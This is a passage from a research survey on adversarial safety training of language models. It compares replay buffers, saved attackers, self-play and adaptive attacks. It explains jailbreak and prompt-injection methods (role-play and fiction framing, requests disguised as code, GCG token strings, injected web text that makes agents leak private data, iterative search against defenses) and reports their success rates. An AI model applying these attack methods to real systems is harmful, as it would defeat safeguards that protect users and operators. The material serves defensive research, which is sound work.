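Training each new defender on the whole buffer is close to DAgger, which trains each new model on all the data collected so far. Learning new attacks can't overwrite what was learned about old ones in an earlier round, because each defender learns all of them in the same training run. But training takes longer as the buffer grows, and anything an earlier defender learned is lost unless the buffer contains examples of it.

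Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 goals that they had kept out of training. The attacker made eight attempts at each goal and succeeded on that goal if any attempt worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55% |
| After iteration 1 | Original | 73% |
| After iteration 1 | Retrained once | 4% |
| After iteration 2 | Retrained once | 9% |
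| After iteration 2 | Retrained from the original on the larger buffer | 7% |

Retraining clearly works against the attacker that supplied the data, since the drop from 73% to 4% is far too large to be chance. The drop from 9% to 7% is a difference of two goals and could easily be noise.

The attacker's change of methods between iterations shows how forgetting could arise. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of the strategies that succeeded against the original defender, but less than 5% of those that succeeded against the retrained one. If the retrained defender had then been trained only on its latest failures, it would have had little further practice against role-play. Running the attacker from iteration 1 against the final defender would show most clearly whether the buffer prevented a relapse, but the main results don't include that pairing.

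They do include six known kinds of attack, which succeeded against the original defender 12.5% of the time on average. (The paper gives 15.0%, apparently because it divides the six results by five.) Most of that average comes from one attack that disguises requests as computer code, which succeeded 68.5% of the time. None of the others exceeded 4%. The average fell to 0.2% after the first retraining and zero after the second, so there was no relapse on these attacks.

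The defender has little opportunity to forget anything in two iterations. Wang and colleagues also don't report a defender that continued from the first retrained version, so it is unclear whether going back to the original made any difference. A fair comparison would need two more defenders, both continuing from the first retrained version. One would train on only the new attacks, to show how much the defender forgets without old cases. The other would train on the whole buffer, to show whether replay is enough to prevent that forgetting.

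The SEAS experiment by Diao and colleagues suggests the opposite, since updating the original model once on pooled data worked worse than updating it over three successive rounds. But much of the pooled data came from later defenders, whereas in Lifelong Safety Alignment one outside model wrote all the refusals.

### Saving the attackers

A failure buffer keeps attacks, but training can also keep the attackers that wrote them and let them produce new ones. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, a method for agents that use websites, which does this to prevent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In the paper's example, an agent learns to resist one pattern of attack but forgets how to resist an earlier one, and has to relearn the earlier defense when the attacker switches back.

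ARLAS trains an agent against an attacker that inserts text into web pages to trick the agent into leaking a user's private information. For each episode, it picks the agent's opponent from all the attackers saved so far, each with equal probability. The agent therefore learns to respond to the average past attacker, as in fictitious play. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, which encourages it to find new attacks instead of repeating ones that only worked on weaker agents.

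Choosing attackers with equal probability gives the agent less practice against new attacks the longer training runs. By the fifteenth iteration, each attacker gets about one episode in fifteen, including the newest, which is usually the most dangerous.

The ARLAS team tested agents from different points in training against attackers from different points, which is the right way to look for forgetting. Every attacker with reported results had the same or a lower success rate against the agents from iterations 10 and 15 than against the agent from iteration 5. One early attacker succeeded 24% of the time against the iteration 5 agent and 19% against both later agents. The strongest attacker's success rate fell from 45% to 42% and then 37%. So the agent did not become more vulnerable on average.

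Removing the saved attackers and training only against the newest one raised the strongest attacker's success rate against the final agent from 34% to 41%. The average across all test conditions rose from 12% to 15%. Wang and colleagues ran three random seeds, and the standard errors for the strongest attacker were 2 points or less, so the 7-point difference is probably real. However, that attacker came from the run with saved attackers, so only the agent from that run had practiced against the attacker's earlier versions. There are also no results from intermediate points in the run without saved attackers, so it is unclear whether its agent forgot old attacks or just met less varied ones.

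CoER keeps saved copies of both sides. It also measures how often the agent completes its task without falling for an attack, because a low attack success rate can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues tested a finished Lifelong Safety Alignment defender on their agent tasks, adaptive injections succeeded 2.4% of the time, but the model completed only 7.6% of tasks even without an attack. That defender was trained on chat jailbreaks, so the agent tasks were very different from its training.

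In CoER's ablation, "defender-side" history means the current defender faces saved attackers, and "attacker-side" history means the current attacker faces saved defenders. Saved models don't learn, so each choice also affects how much training the two current models get. The table shows results before the final supervised stage. The training shares are calculated from the mix of opponents in each version and exclude tasks with no attack.

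| Saved opponents | Attacked tasks that train the defender | Attacked tasks that train the attacker | Safe task completion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 51.7% | 28.5% |
| Attackers, for the defender to face | 100% | 40% | 52.1% | 28.0% |
| Defenders, for the attacker to face | 50% | 90% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Both | 75% | 65% | 54.1% | 26.4% |

The second row is the most direct test of whether practice against old attackers helps, and it shows almost no benefit. The defender completed 619 of 1,187 tasks safely, compared with 614 without any saved opponents. Training the attacker against old defenders helped slightly more, with 625 safe completions, even though the defender in that run never trained against a saved attacker and had half as many attacked tasks. Using both old attackers and old defenders produced 642.

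Each version was trained only once, so even the 28-task difference between the first and last rows may be partly due to chance. If the difference is real, much of it could come from better attackers. Against an untrained defender, the attacker from the run with both kinds of history succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the one trained without history.

How CoER chooses its saved opponents may also limit what the defender remembers. It can run four saved versions of each side at a time and favors those with the highest rewards. Once there are at least twice as many candidates as places, it drops the weaker half. Like AlphaStar, it therefore concentrates on opponents that still cause trouble, but it reserves no places for old attackers that the defender once mastered. CoER can drop such an attacker, and if the defender later forgets how to resist it, nothing in training will reveal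 this.

Saved attackers made a much bigger difference in the final supervised stage. In that stage, they attacked stronger models, and the defender was then trained to copy those models' safe runs. Across three evaluations, the stage cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2% and raised safe task completion from 54.8% to 76.2%.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared demonstrations collected under saved attackers with the same number collected under fixed attacks. When they started from the defender that had already trained against the attacker, the attack success rate was 9.0% after training on the fixed-attack demonstrations and 0.25% after training on the saved-attacker ones. When they started from an untrained defender, the rates were 15.0% and 6.0%. So the saved attackers were more useful for producing good examples than as opponents in reinforcement learning. Some of the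 improvement also comes from copying a better model, since only 0.4% of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, which supplied about four-fifths of the demonstrations.

CoER also tests its final defender against old attackers. Four saved attackers each made two attempts at every case, and at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the defender that had copied demonstrations under fixed attacks. The attackers came from the group that had helped produce the final defender's training data, so the test mostly measures how well that defender retained what it had practiced. CoER gives no matching scores from earlier in training, so the remaining failures could be relapses or attacks the defender had never learned to resist.

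### Choosing between attacks and attackers

Nobody in these projects compared stored attacks with saved attackers using equal computation, but another CoER experiment gives some idea of what a recording would lose. A trained attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 38.8% of the time when it could see the defender's actions and its own earlier attempts. Without that information, it succeeded 29.6% of the time. A recorded injection can't respond to the defender either, so a buffer of recordings would probably understate the danger of an attacker that adapts.

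That realism takes a lot of hardware. CoER used 40 GPUs to generate training runs and reserved 16 of them for saved opponents, half of which were attackers. In a single-prompt jailbreak, the attacker has no feedback to use, so stored prompts lose much less realism.

Stored prompts are also better than saved attackers for detecting a relapse. A saved attacker writes something different each time, so it is hard to tell whether the defender has forgotten a particular attack or is facing a better one. A developer who uses saved attackers could keep a few hundred successful prompts from each attacker before dropping it, and retest them regularly alongside recently solved cases. If the old prompts started working again more often than the recent ones, the developer would have a reason to bring the attacker back.

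## Why can training stall while failures remain?

Replaying a failure helps only if the defender learns from it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together until both models' rewards leveled off, after around 500 steps. The trained defender still complied with about a quarter of the prompts in Do-Anything-Now (DAN), a public collection of role-play jailbreaks.

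Training can stall while failures remain for several reasons. The stored cases may give the algorithm nothing to learn from, some of them may be impossible to solve, or the attacker may keep finding the same failure. These problems look alike on a training curve but need different remedies.

### When every answer gets the same reward

Bullwinkel and colleagues used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the group's average:

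$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant, and A is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a defender writes eight answers to a stored jailbreak and earns 1 for each safe answer and 0 for each unsafe one. If only one answer is safe, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are unsafe, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. The same happens if all eight are safe.

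If p is the pass rate, meaning the chance that an answer is safe, then the chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | Groups with both kinds | Answers written per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 34% | 24 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 57% | 14 |
| 25% | 0.188 | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | 8 |

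The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the defender handles safely 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it handles safely 1% of the time.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much there is to learn more directly. Let s(y) be the change in the weights that makes answer y more likely. Averaged over all the answers the model might write, s is zero, because making some answers more likely makes others less likely. If s₁ is the average over safe answers and s₀ the average over unsafe ones, then p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = 0. The pass rate rises fastest in the direction p·s₁, and substituting the first equation gives

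$$\nabla p = p\,s_1 = p(1-p)\,(s_1-s_0)$$

The strength of the learning signal depends on how much safe and unsafe answers differ, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. For a given difference, the signal is 25 times weaker at a 1% pass rate than at 50%. GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of rewards in the group. In a very large group, σ is about √(p(1 − p)), so the signal would be only 5 times weaker. In groups of eight, however, most prompts with a 1% pass rate don't produce both safe and unsafe answers, and the average update is still about 18 times weaker.

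This is a problem for buffers that replay the most dangerous attacks first. If ten stored attacks each have a 1% pass rate, sampling a group of eight answers for each requires generating 80 answers and produces, on average, less than one usable group. Prompt Replay, a method for reusing prompts in GRPO training, favors prompts of medium difficulty for this reason. But the defender still has to learn to resist the attacks that nearly always work. One solution is to train it on a written refusal, since supervised training doesn't need the defender to produce a safe answer itself.

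Judge errors turn the hardest cases from uninformative to harmful. If a judge misses one unsafe answer in ten, 57% of the groups with eight unsafe answers will appear to contain a safe one, and training will then make the mislabeled answer more likely. Scoring answers on a scale from 0 to 1, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, makes exact ties rarer, but GRPO's formula ignores the overall size of the differences, so seven scores of 0 and one of 0.01 produce nearly the same advantages as seven scores of 0 and one of 1.

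Attackers have the same difficulty when they rarely succeed. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers with GRPO in groups of 16 attacks per harmful goal. Early on, about 4% of attacks succeeded and 39% of groups contained both successes and failures. By the end, 40% of attacks succeeded and 89% of groups were mixed. If all goals were equally hard, the formula would predict that 50% of groups would be mixed at first and nearly all by the end. The actual shares were lower because some goals were much harder than others.

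A weak attacker also leaves the defender with little to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when neither model had been trained in its role beforehand, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Without this step, the final defender's ASR was 29.4% instead of 22.9% on DAN, and 7.1% instead of 4.9% on HarmBench, another jailbreak test. The defender did worse on all four safety tests without it, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs per version and standard deviations were as high as 17 points.

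### When a failure can't be fixed

Some cases have a pass rate of zero because no answer would pass. For example, a judge might flag every possible reply to a prompt.

Researchers who train agents on generated game levels rank the levels by regret to avoid replaying impossible ones. Regret is the highest reward any agent could earn on a level minus the reward the current agent earns. An impossible level has zero regret because even a perfect agent would fail it. Computing regret exactly requires knowing the highest possible reward, so methods use substitutes such as the prediction errors in Prioritized Level Replay.

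Training can stall even when regret is measured exactly. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner send the defender an identical question about a drug dose, and it should answer the nurse and refuse the poisoner. A defender that knew the sender could earn a reward of 1 in both cases. The real defender can't tell them apart, so it minimizes its worst-case regret by answering half the time, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each case. Suppose the defender also has a regret of 0.4 on a hundred encoded attacks, all of which it could learn to resist. An attacker that looks for the highest regret will send only the drug question. The defender can't reduce its regret on that question any further, so training stops improving it and the hundred encoded attacks keep working.

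*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem in agents trained on levels chosen by an adversary. Minimizing the agent's largest regret gives a worst-case guarantee, but once the agent reaches that minimum, the adversary picks only levels on which the agent can't improve. In the paper's experiments, learning stopped early even though the agent could still have improved on other levels.

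Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It keeps the worst-case guarantee but also requires the policy to act sensibly on every other level, given what the agent can observe. In the example above, the defender would have to keep the drug question at 0.5 and also fix the encoded attacks. They proved that their training algorithm, ReMiDi, produces such a policy if it converges, and in their experiments it kept learning after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

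A failure buffer could use this idea by setting aside cases that haven't improved after many replays and choosing the hardest of the rest. Favoring medium pass rates wouldn't be enough. If the defender answers the drug question half the time, its pass rate is 50%, which gives the question the highest possible value of p(1 − p). The question's groups nearly always contain both answers and refusals, but the nurse's version pushes the defender toward answering and the poisoner's toward refusing, so on average the updates cancel.

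### When the attacker keeps repeating itself

Neither explanation fits the DAN failures well. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their method, AdvGRPO, with AdvGame, which trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender using preferences between pairs of answers. AdvGame reduced the ASR on DAN to 10.3%, compared with 24.0% for the better of the two AdvGRPO defenders. This means many of the remaining failures were fixable. Some of the difference may come from AdvGame's defender refusing more often overall, since it answered only 81% of the safe prompts in the XSTest over-refusal test, while AdvGRPO's answered 94%.

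Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that training stalled because of their attacker, which settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two ways to make it more varied, both acting on the choice of individual tokens. One added a bonus for less predictable wording, which improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the randomness of the attacker's wording stable, but the attacker went on using the same dominant strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, because an attacker can phrase a fictional scenario in thousands of ways without ever trying an encoded request.

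In the three runs with groups of 16, Tava measured how quickly attacks narrow. Each run updated a 14-billion-parameter attacker 24 times and a smaller defender 12 times. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava used a language model to turn the attacks into vectors, then averaged the distances between attacks on the same goal. It divided this average by the untrained attacker's average and called the result attack diversity retention. A value of 0.75 means the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread.

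Diversity first rose well above 1 in two of the three runs, but the runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the chance that the first attack on a goal beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Part of the drop in diversity comes from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final diversity values to around 0.7.

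### Does training the defender cause the narrowing?

One possible explanation is that the defender learns to block most attacks, leaving the attacker only a few that still work. Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tested this by training one attacker against a defender that never changed.

| Version | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates |
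|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Both trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacks narrowed even with a frozen defender. Training the defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates but didn't prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each version ran only once, and the first two versions differed by 0.16 after the second update even though they were identical up to then. The three earlier runs had diversity of 0.70 to 0.76 after 12 updates, so 0.891 was unusually high for a run with a trained defender. The frozen version's diversity was still well below that of all four runs with a trained defender.

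The defender was also trained very lightly, with about 12 small steps per update, and by the end more than half of the attacks on the current defender still worked. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect, in either direction, with a defender that blocks more attacks.

Tava's records suggest that the attacker's reward is the likely cause. The reward depends only on whether an attack succeeds, so another version of a familiar attack gets the same reward as a new kind of attack if both succeed. From the first update onward, successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general. Attacks that most closely resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest, whether or not the defender had just been updated.

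GRPO can turn a small edge like this into near-total dominance. Late in the run that trained both models, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. Suppose each kind makes up half of a group. The average reward is 0.57, so attacks with the common opening get an average advantage of about +0.10 and the others get about −0.10. Training therefore discourages the other attacks even though they work more than half the time. When the common opening reaches 85% of attacks, roughly its share at the end of the run, the others' average advantage falls to about −0.17. Tava recorded values of −0.12 to −0.18 while the common opening was taking over. But Tava did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop, so this explanation remains untested.

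The defender's training data narrowed too. In the run that trained both models, each defender update used 64 attacks, and the share of these that used fiction or hypotheticals rose from 16% to 56% in six rounds.

### One model playing both sides

The frozen-defender result seems to conflict with Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. As the defender, it responds to the rewritten request. The attacker earns reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender earns reward if it avoids both mistakes. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes.

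The method's guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. If unsafe answers earn the defender a negative reward and refusals earn zero, the defender's average reward at equilibrium can't be below zero, because it can always refuse. If some prompt produced a negative reward, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, so the players wouldn't be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, then, the defender has a safe answer to every prompt, at least according to the judge.

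Self-RedTeam found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender collapsed into a few patterns, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests had nothing to do with them. Attacks from self-play, where the defender also changes, were 17.8% more diverse. This differs from Tava's finding that a changing defender only delays the collapse, but Self-RedTeam also started from thousands of different requests, rewarded the attacker for preserving their intent and let it reason privately. In an earlier version of the paper, self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so a changing defender was not enough by itself in that experiment either.

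*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training collapses into "self-consistency". It first points out that the theorem's guarantee also covers useless defenders. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns more than zero, a defender that refuses everything cannot earn more by changing, so that pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. This criticism is fair for the theorem but weaker for the method, because Self-RedTeam's actual rewards penalize the defender for refusing harmless requests.

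Their second argument concerns the shared weights. With r for the defender's reward, x for the attack and y for the answer, they write the combined update as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the defender and the second trains the attacker. If an attack fails, r is positive, so the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If it succeeds, both effects reverse. Because the same weights generate both texts, training one role also changes the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then drifts toward agreement with itself and produces attacks that its own defender can handle.

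The earlier version of Self-RedTeam similarly reports that its attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks. The paper treats this as a safety benefit of sharing weights between the attacker and defender. But it makes failures harder to find, because an attacker that has learned the defender's caution will leave some weaknesses unexplored.

La Malfa and colleagues' alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate set of small added weights for each role. Its attackers had success rates about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when the two methods' models played each other, and about 15% higher against the original model. This is good evidence that training the roles separately can produce stronger attackers, but weaker evidence that conflicting updates were the cause. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) later compared the directions in which the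 two roles would change the shared weights. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated, one comparison on malicious prompts gave −0.005, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In the Safety Self-Play experiments, giving each role its own model also made the defender easier to attack, which is the reverse of what this theory would suggest.

### Patching the defender and restarting the attacker

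Active Attacks, a method that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Active Attacks*, deals with repetition by making the attacker's favorite tricks stop working. The attacker trains for 5,000 steps in total, and after every 1,000 steps the procedure is:

1. Ask the defender to write refusals to all the successful attacks found so far, and train it on them.
2. Reset the attacker to its starting weights.
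3. Clear the attacker's replay buffer, whose rewards describe the defender before it was patched.
4. Keep the successful attacks in a separate collection and start the next round.

Patching the defender removes the reward for familiar attacks, and resetting the attacker removes its tendency to produce them. The intermediate defenders serve mainly to push the attacker toward new weaknesses. For the final safety training, Yun and colleagues train an attacker to imitate the successful attacks from every round, use it to write 1,024 prompts, and train the original defender to refuse them. The final defender therefore learns from all the rounds together, but through prompts written by this attacker rather than the stored ones.

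The attacker's training objective comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets) and encourages variety. It aims to sample each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of always producing the one with the highest reward. Yun and colleagues found that the attacker still got stuck on one subject, such as ways to find somebody's home address. They gave the attacker the same number of attempts with and without Active Attacks, and the extra defender training added only about 6% to the running time.

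The finished defenders were then tested against six kinds of attacker. The defense rate (the share of attacks resisted) rose from 91.0% to 99.7%, averaged over four defenders with three runs each.

| Source of the test attacks | Defender trained with GFlowNet attacks | Defender trained with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model shown example attacks | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Model trained on example attacks | 99.7% | 99.8% |
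| REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 83.6% | 99.3% |
| GFlowNet | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Active Attacks | 71.9% | 99.6% |

More than half of the gain comes from the last row, where only one defender had trained on attacks from the method used in the test. Without that row, the average rises from 94.8% to 99.7%, which is still a large reduction in failures.

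Some of the failures counted may be the judge's mistakes. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the judge classified as unsafe specialized advice. Blocking obvious attacks may have pushed the attacker toward the judge's mistakes as well as toward new weaknesses in the defender, and a defender trained on those mistakes would learn to refuse reasonable questions. Yun and colleagues tested one defender on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and found little change, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal.

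The experiments in Active Attacks don't show how much of the gain came from resetting the attacker. They vary the attacker model, the judge, the reinforcement learning method and the number of rounds, but never patch the defender without also resetting the attacker. Diversity rose with each round and leveled off after five, which supports the procedure as a whole. The reset may well matter, since Tava's attackers were never reset and narrowed despite regular updates to the defender. However, those updates were much lighter than the patches in Active Attacks. Separating the two effects would take one run that patches the defender without resetting the attacker, and another that resets the attacker against an unchanged defender.

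## Does the model learn a general defence or only the stored attacks?

A defender's results on the attacks in its own buffer can keep improving after it has stopped getting safer, so a developer has to test it on other attacks to notice. Four kinds of test are useful, and they get harder as their attacks differ more from those in the buffer.

| Test | Example, if the buffer holds role-play attacks | What a low ASR suggests |
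|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | The same role-play prompts again | The defender learned these cases and hasn't forgotten them |
| New prompts from the same family | New stories with new harmful goals | It learned more than the exact wording |
| Unseen families | Requests disguised as code or split over several turns | It learned something that different methods of attack have in common |
| Adaptive attacks | An attacker that revises its prompts after each refusal | This attacker, with this much effort, finds few weaknesses |

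Suppose the buffer holds 500 prompts that wrap a request for a phishing message in a story. The defender might learn to refuse prompts containing phrases that recur in those 500, and then a story in different words would still work. Or it might learn to refuse every request inside a story, and then the same request disguised as code would still work.

Even a defender that resists nearly every attack from every known family can be easy to beat for somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

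$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 800 attempts succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time. With p = 0.1%, that falls to 55%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to get through than others, but a good attacker also learns from the model's refusals. The first three tests usually measure an average over a list of prompts, while adversarial training is meant to protect against the worst prompt an attacker could find.

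### R2D2 and its changing pool

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced an early method that trained a language model on a pool of changing attacks. They called it R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. Its attacker was GCG, whose strings of tokens push the model to begin its answer with a chosen harmful text. GCG needed about 20 minutes on one GPU to attack a 7-billion-parameter model once, far too long to repeat at every update. R2D2 therefore keeps 180 attacks and improves them a little at a time:

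1. Draw 8 of the 180 cases at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the current model, and save the changed prompts.
3. Compute a loss that makes the harmful text less likely and another that makes a fixed refusal more likely.
4. Add the ordinary training loss on normal conversations and update the weights.
5. After every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool (36 cases) from scratch to keep the attacks varied.

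The pool shows how much compute storing attacks can save, although it isn't strictly a failure buffer, because it keeps cases whether or not they work and doesn't prioritise any of them. The run drew 4,000 cases over 500 updates. A full GCG search for every draw would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas the whole run took 128. However, the attacks were weaker, because the search averaged about 40 GCG steps per case, counting both the original cases and their replacements, compared with 500 in a standard GCG attack.

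GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time. The next most robust models in the comparison, two versions of Llama 2, had rates of 30.2% and 31.8%. R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but by less for methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are in ordinary language.

A later evaluation was much less favorable. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reached a 100% success rate against R2D2 on 50 harmful requests. They chose a prompt template for each model, then searched for a string to add to it. R2D2 was especially vulnerable to templates that contained worked examples. One plausible reason is that R2D2's losses directly oppose GCG's objective, so the model learned to avoid certain harmful openings when strange strings followed the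 request, which gave it little protection once the rest of the prompt changed too.

### Overfitting without a fixed list

Models can still overfit when the attacks are refreshed. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied image classifiers whose training computed new attacks on every image at every pass, using the current weights, so there was no list of old attacks to memorize. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the models still began to do worse on attacked test images while improving on attacked training images. This happened on four datasets. Stopping training earlier gave about as much robustness as nearly all the more elaborate training methods of the time.

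These models had overfitted to the training images themselves. The equivalent in a language model would be overfitting to the harmful goals. A developer who generates new jailbreaks every round for the same 4,000 goals could end up with a defender that recognizes those goals. New prompts test for this only if their goals are also new.

Earlier work on human-written attacks suggests that collecting them over a longer period helps. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked people to write examples that would fool a model, which they repeatedly retrained to judge whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Previous projects had stopped after one to three rounds, and their models didn't always improve outside the adversarial data. After 20 rounds, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written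 test set than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar. However, the project covered only a small set of paragraphs, so people had time to explore each one thoroughly, which would be impossible for every harmful request.

### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Training can use a frozen list of attacks, a frozen attacker that writes new ones, or an attacker that learns along with the defender. Two projects compared a frozen attacker with a learning one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) presents AdvGame, in which a separate attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests to mislead the defender. The frozen attacker in its comparison had learned only to write in the correct format. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) trains agents that use tools. Its attacker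 invents whole tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs, and the frozen version had already trained on about 10,000 examples of such attacks.

| Project and test | Original model | Attacker frozen | Attacker also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| AdvGame, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame, DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
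| AgentSafeEvo, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| AgentSafeEvo, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |

Training the attacker lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on all five tests, but about 70% to 99% of the total reduction was achieved with a frozen attacker. In AdvGame, training the attacker also mattered less than how the judge scored answers. When the judge scored them one at a time instead of comparing two, the ASR on WildJailbreak was 30.8%, nearly twice the rate with a frozen attacker.

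Neither project included a frozen list of attacks in its comparison, so the table doesn't show how much a developer would lose by never writing new ones. CoER's defender did better after copying demonstrations collected under saved attackers than after copying those collected under fixed templates, which suggests the loss could be large.

The robustness of AdvGame's defenders also carried over unevenly to other attacks. After the Qwen defender trained on attacks in ordinary language, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%, but GCG's fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. This is roughly the reverse of R2D2, which trained on GCG's strings and gained less against PAIR and TAP. The Llama defender, whose training started from requests in the WildJailbreak collection, cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but on DAN's role-play prompts only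 from 49.3% to 42.0%.

In AgentSafeEvo, the final attacker was a much harder test than the public benchmarks. On 100 task descriptions kept out of training, it succeeded against the final defender 49.8% of the time, down from 92.6% against the original model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle tasks like email and banking, attacks on the same defender succeeded only 6.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at AgentDojo would therefore underestimate how vulnerable the defender still was.

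### When the attacker goes second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the model's responses, and using the best prompts to write the next ones. The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of cases where the two approaches could be compared, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

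Three of the defenses had trained the model on existing attacks, so they most closely resemble training on an old buffer. Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions inside data, failed in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, failed in 2% of cases against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors can't explain these figures.

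They conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that in computer vision only training with freshly optimized attacks has given meaningful robustness. The same reasoning led OpenAI to train GPT-Red alongside its defenders. But the fixed attacks used to train these defenses were also fairly weak, and a more recent experiment suggests this may have mattered more than their being fixed.

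In that experiment, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started with Meta-SecAlign's training data, which inserts injections using simple templates. For each of about 19,000 examples, it ran PAIR for 240 attempts against the current version of the defender and trained on the best attempt. It also changed the training loss. The usual loss penalizes the defender for moving away from the original model's behavior on the same injected input, even though the original model often obeys injections. The SecPO loss compares the defender with the original model's behavior on the input without the injection.

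They ran this compute-intensive search on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, saved the attacks, and used them to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without generating any new ones. The attackers in the table adapt to the finished defender. Genetic and TAP are search methods that get 800 attempts per case. PISmith is a language model trained with reinforcement learning against one particular defender, and it gets 10 attempts per case.

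| Model and training attacks | Loss | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, templates | Usual | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
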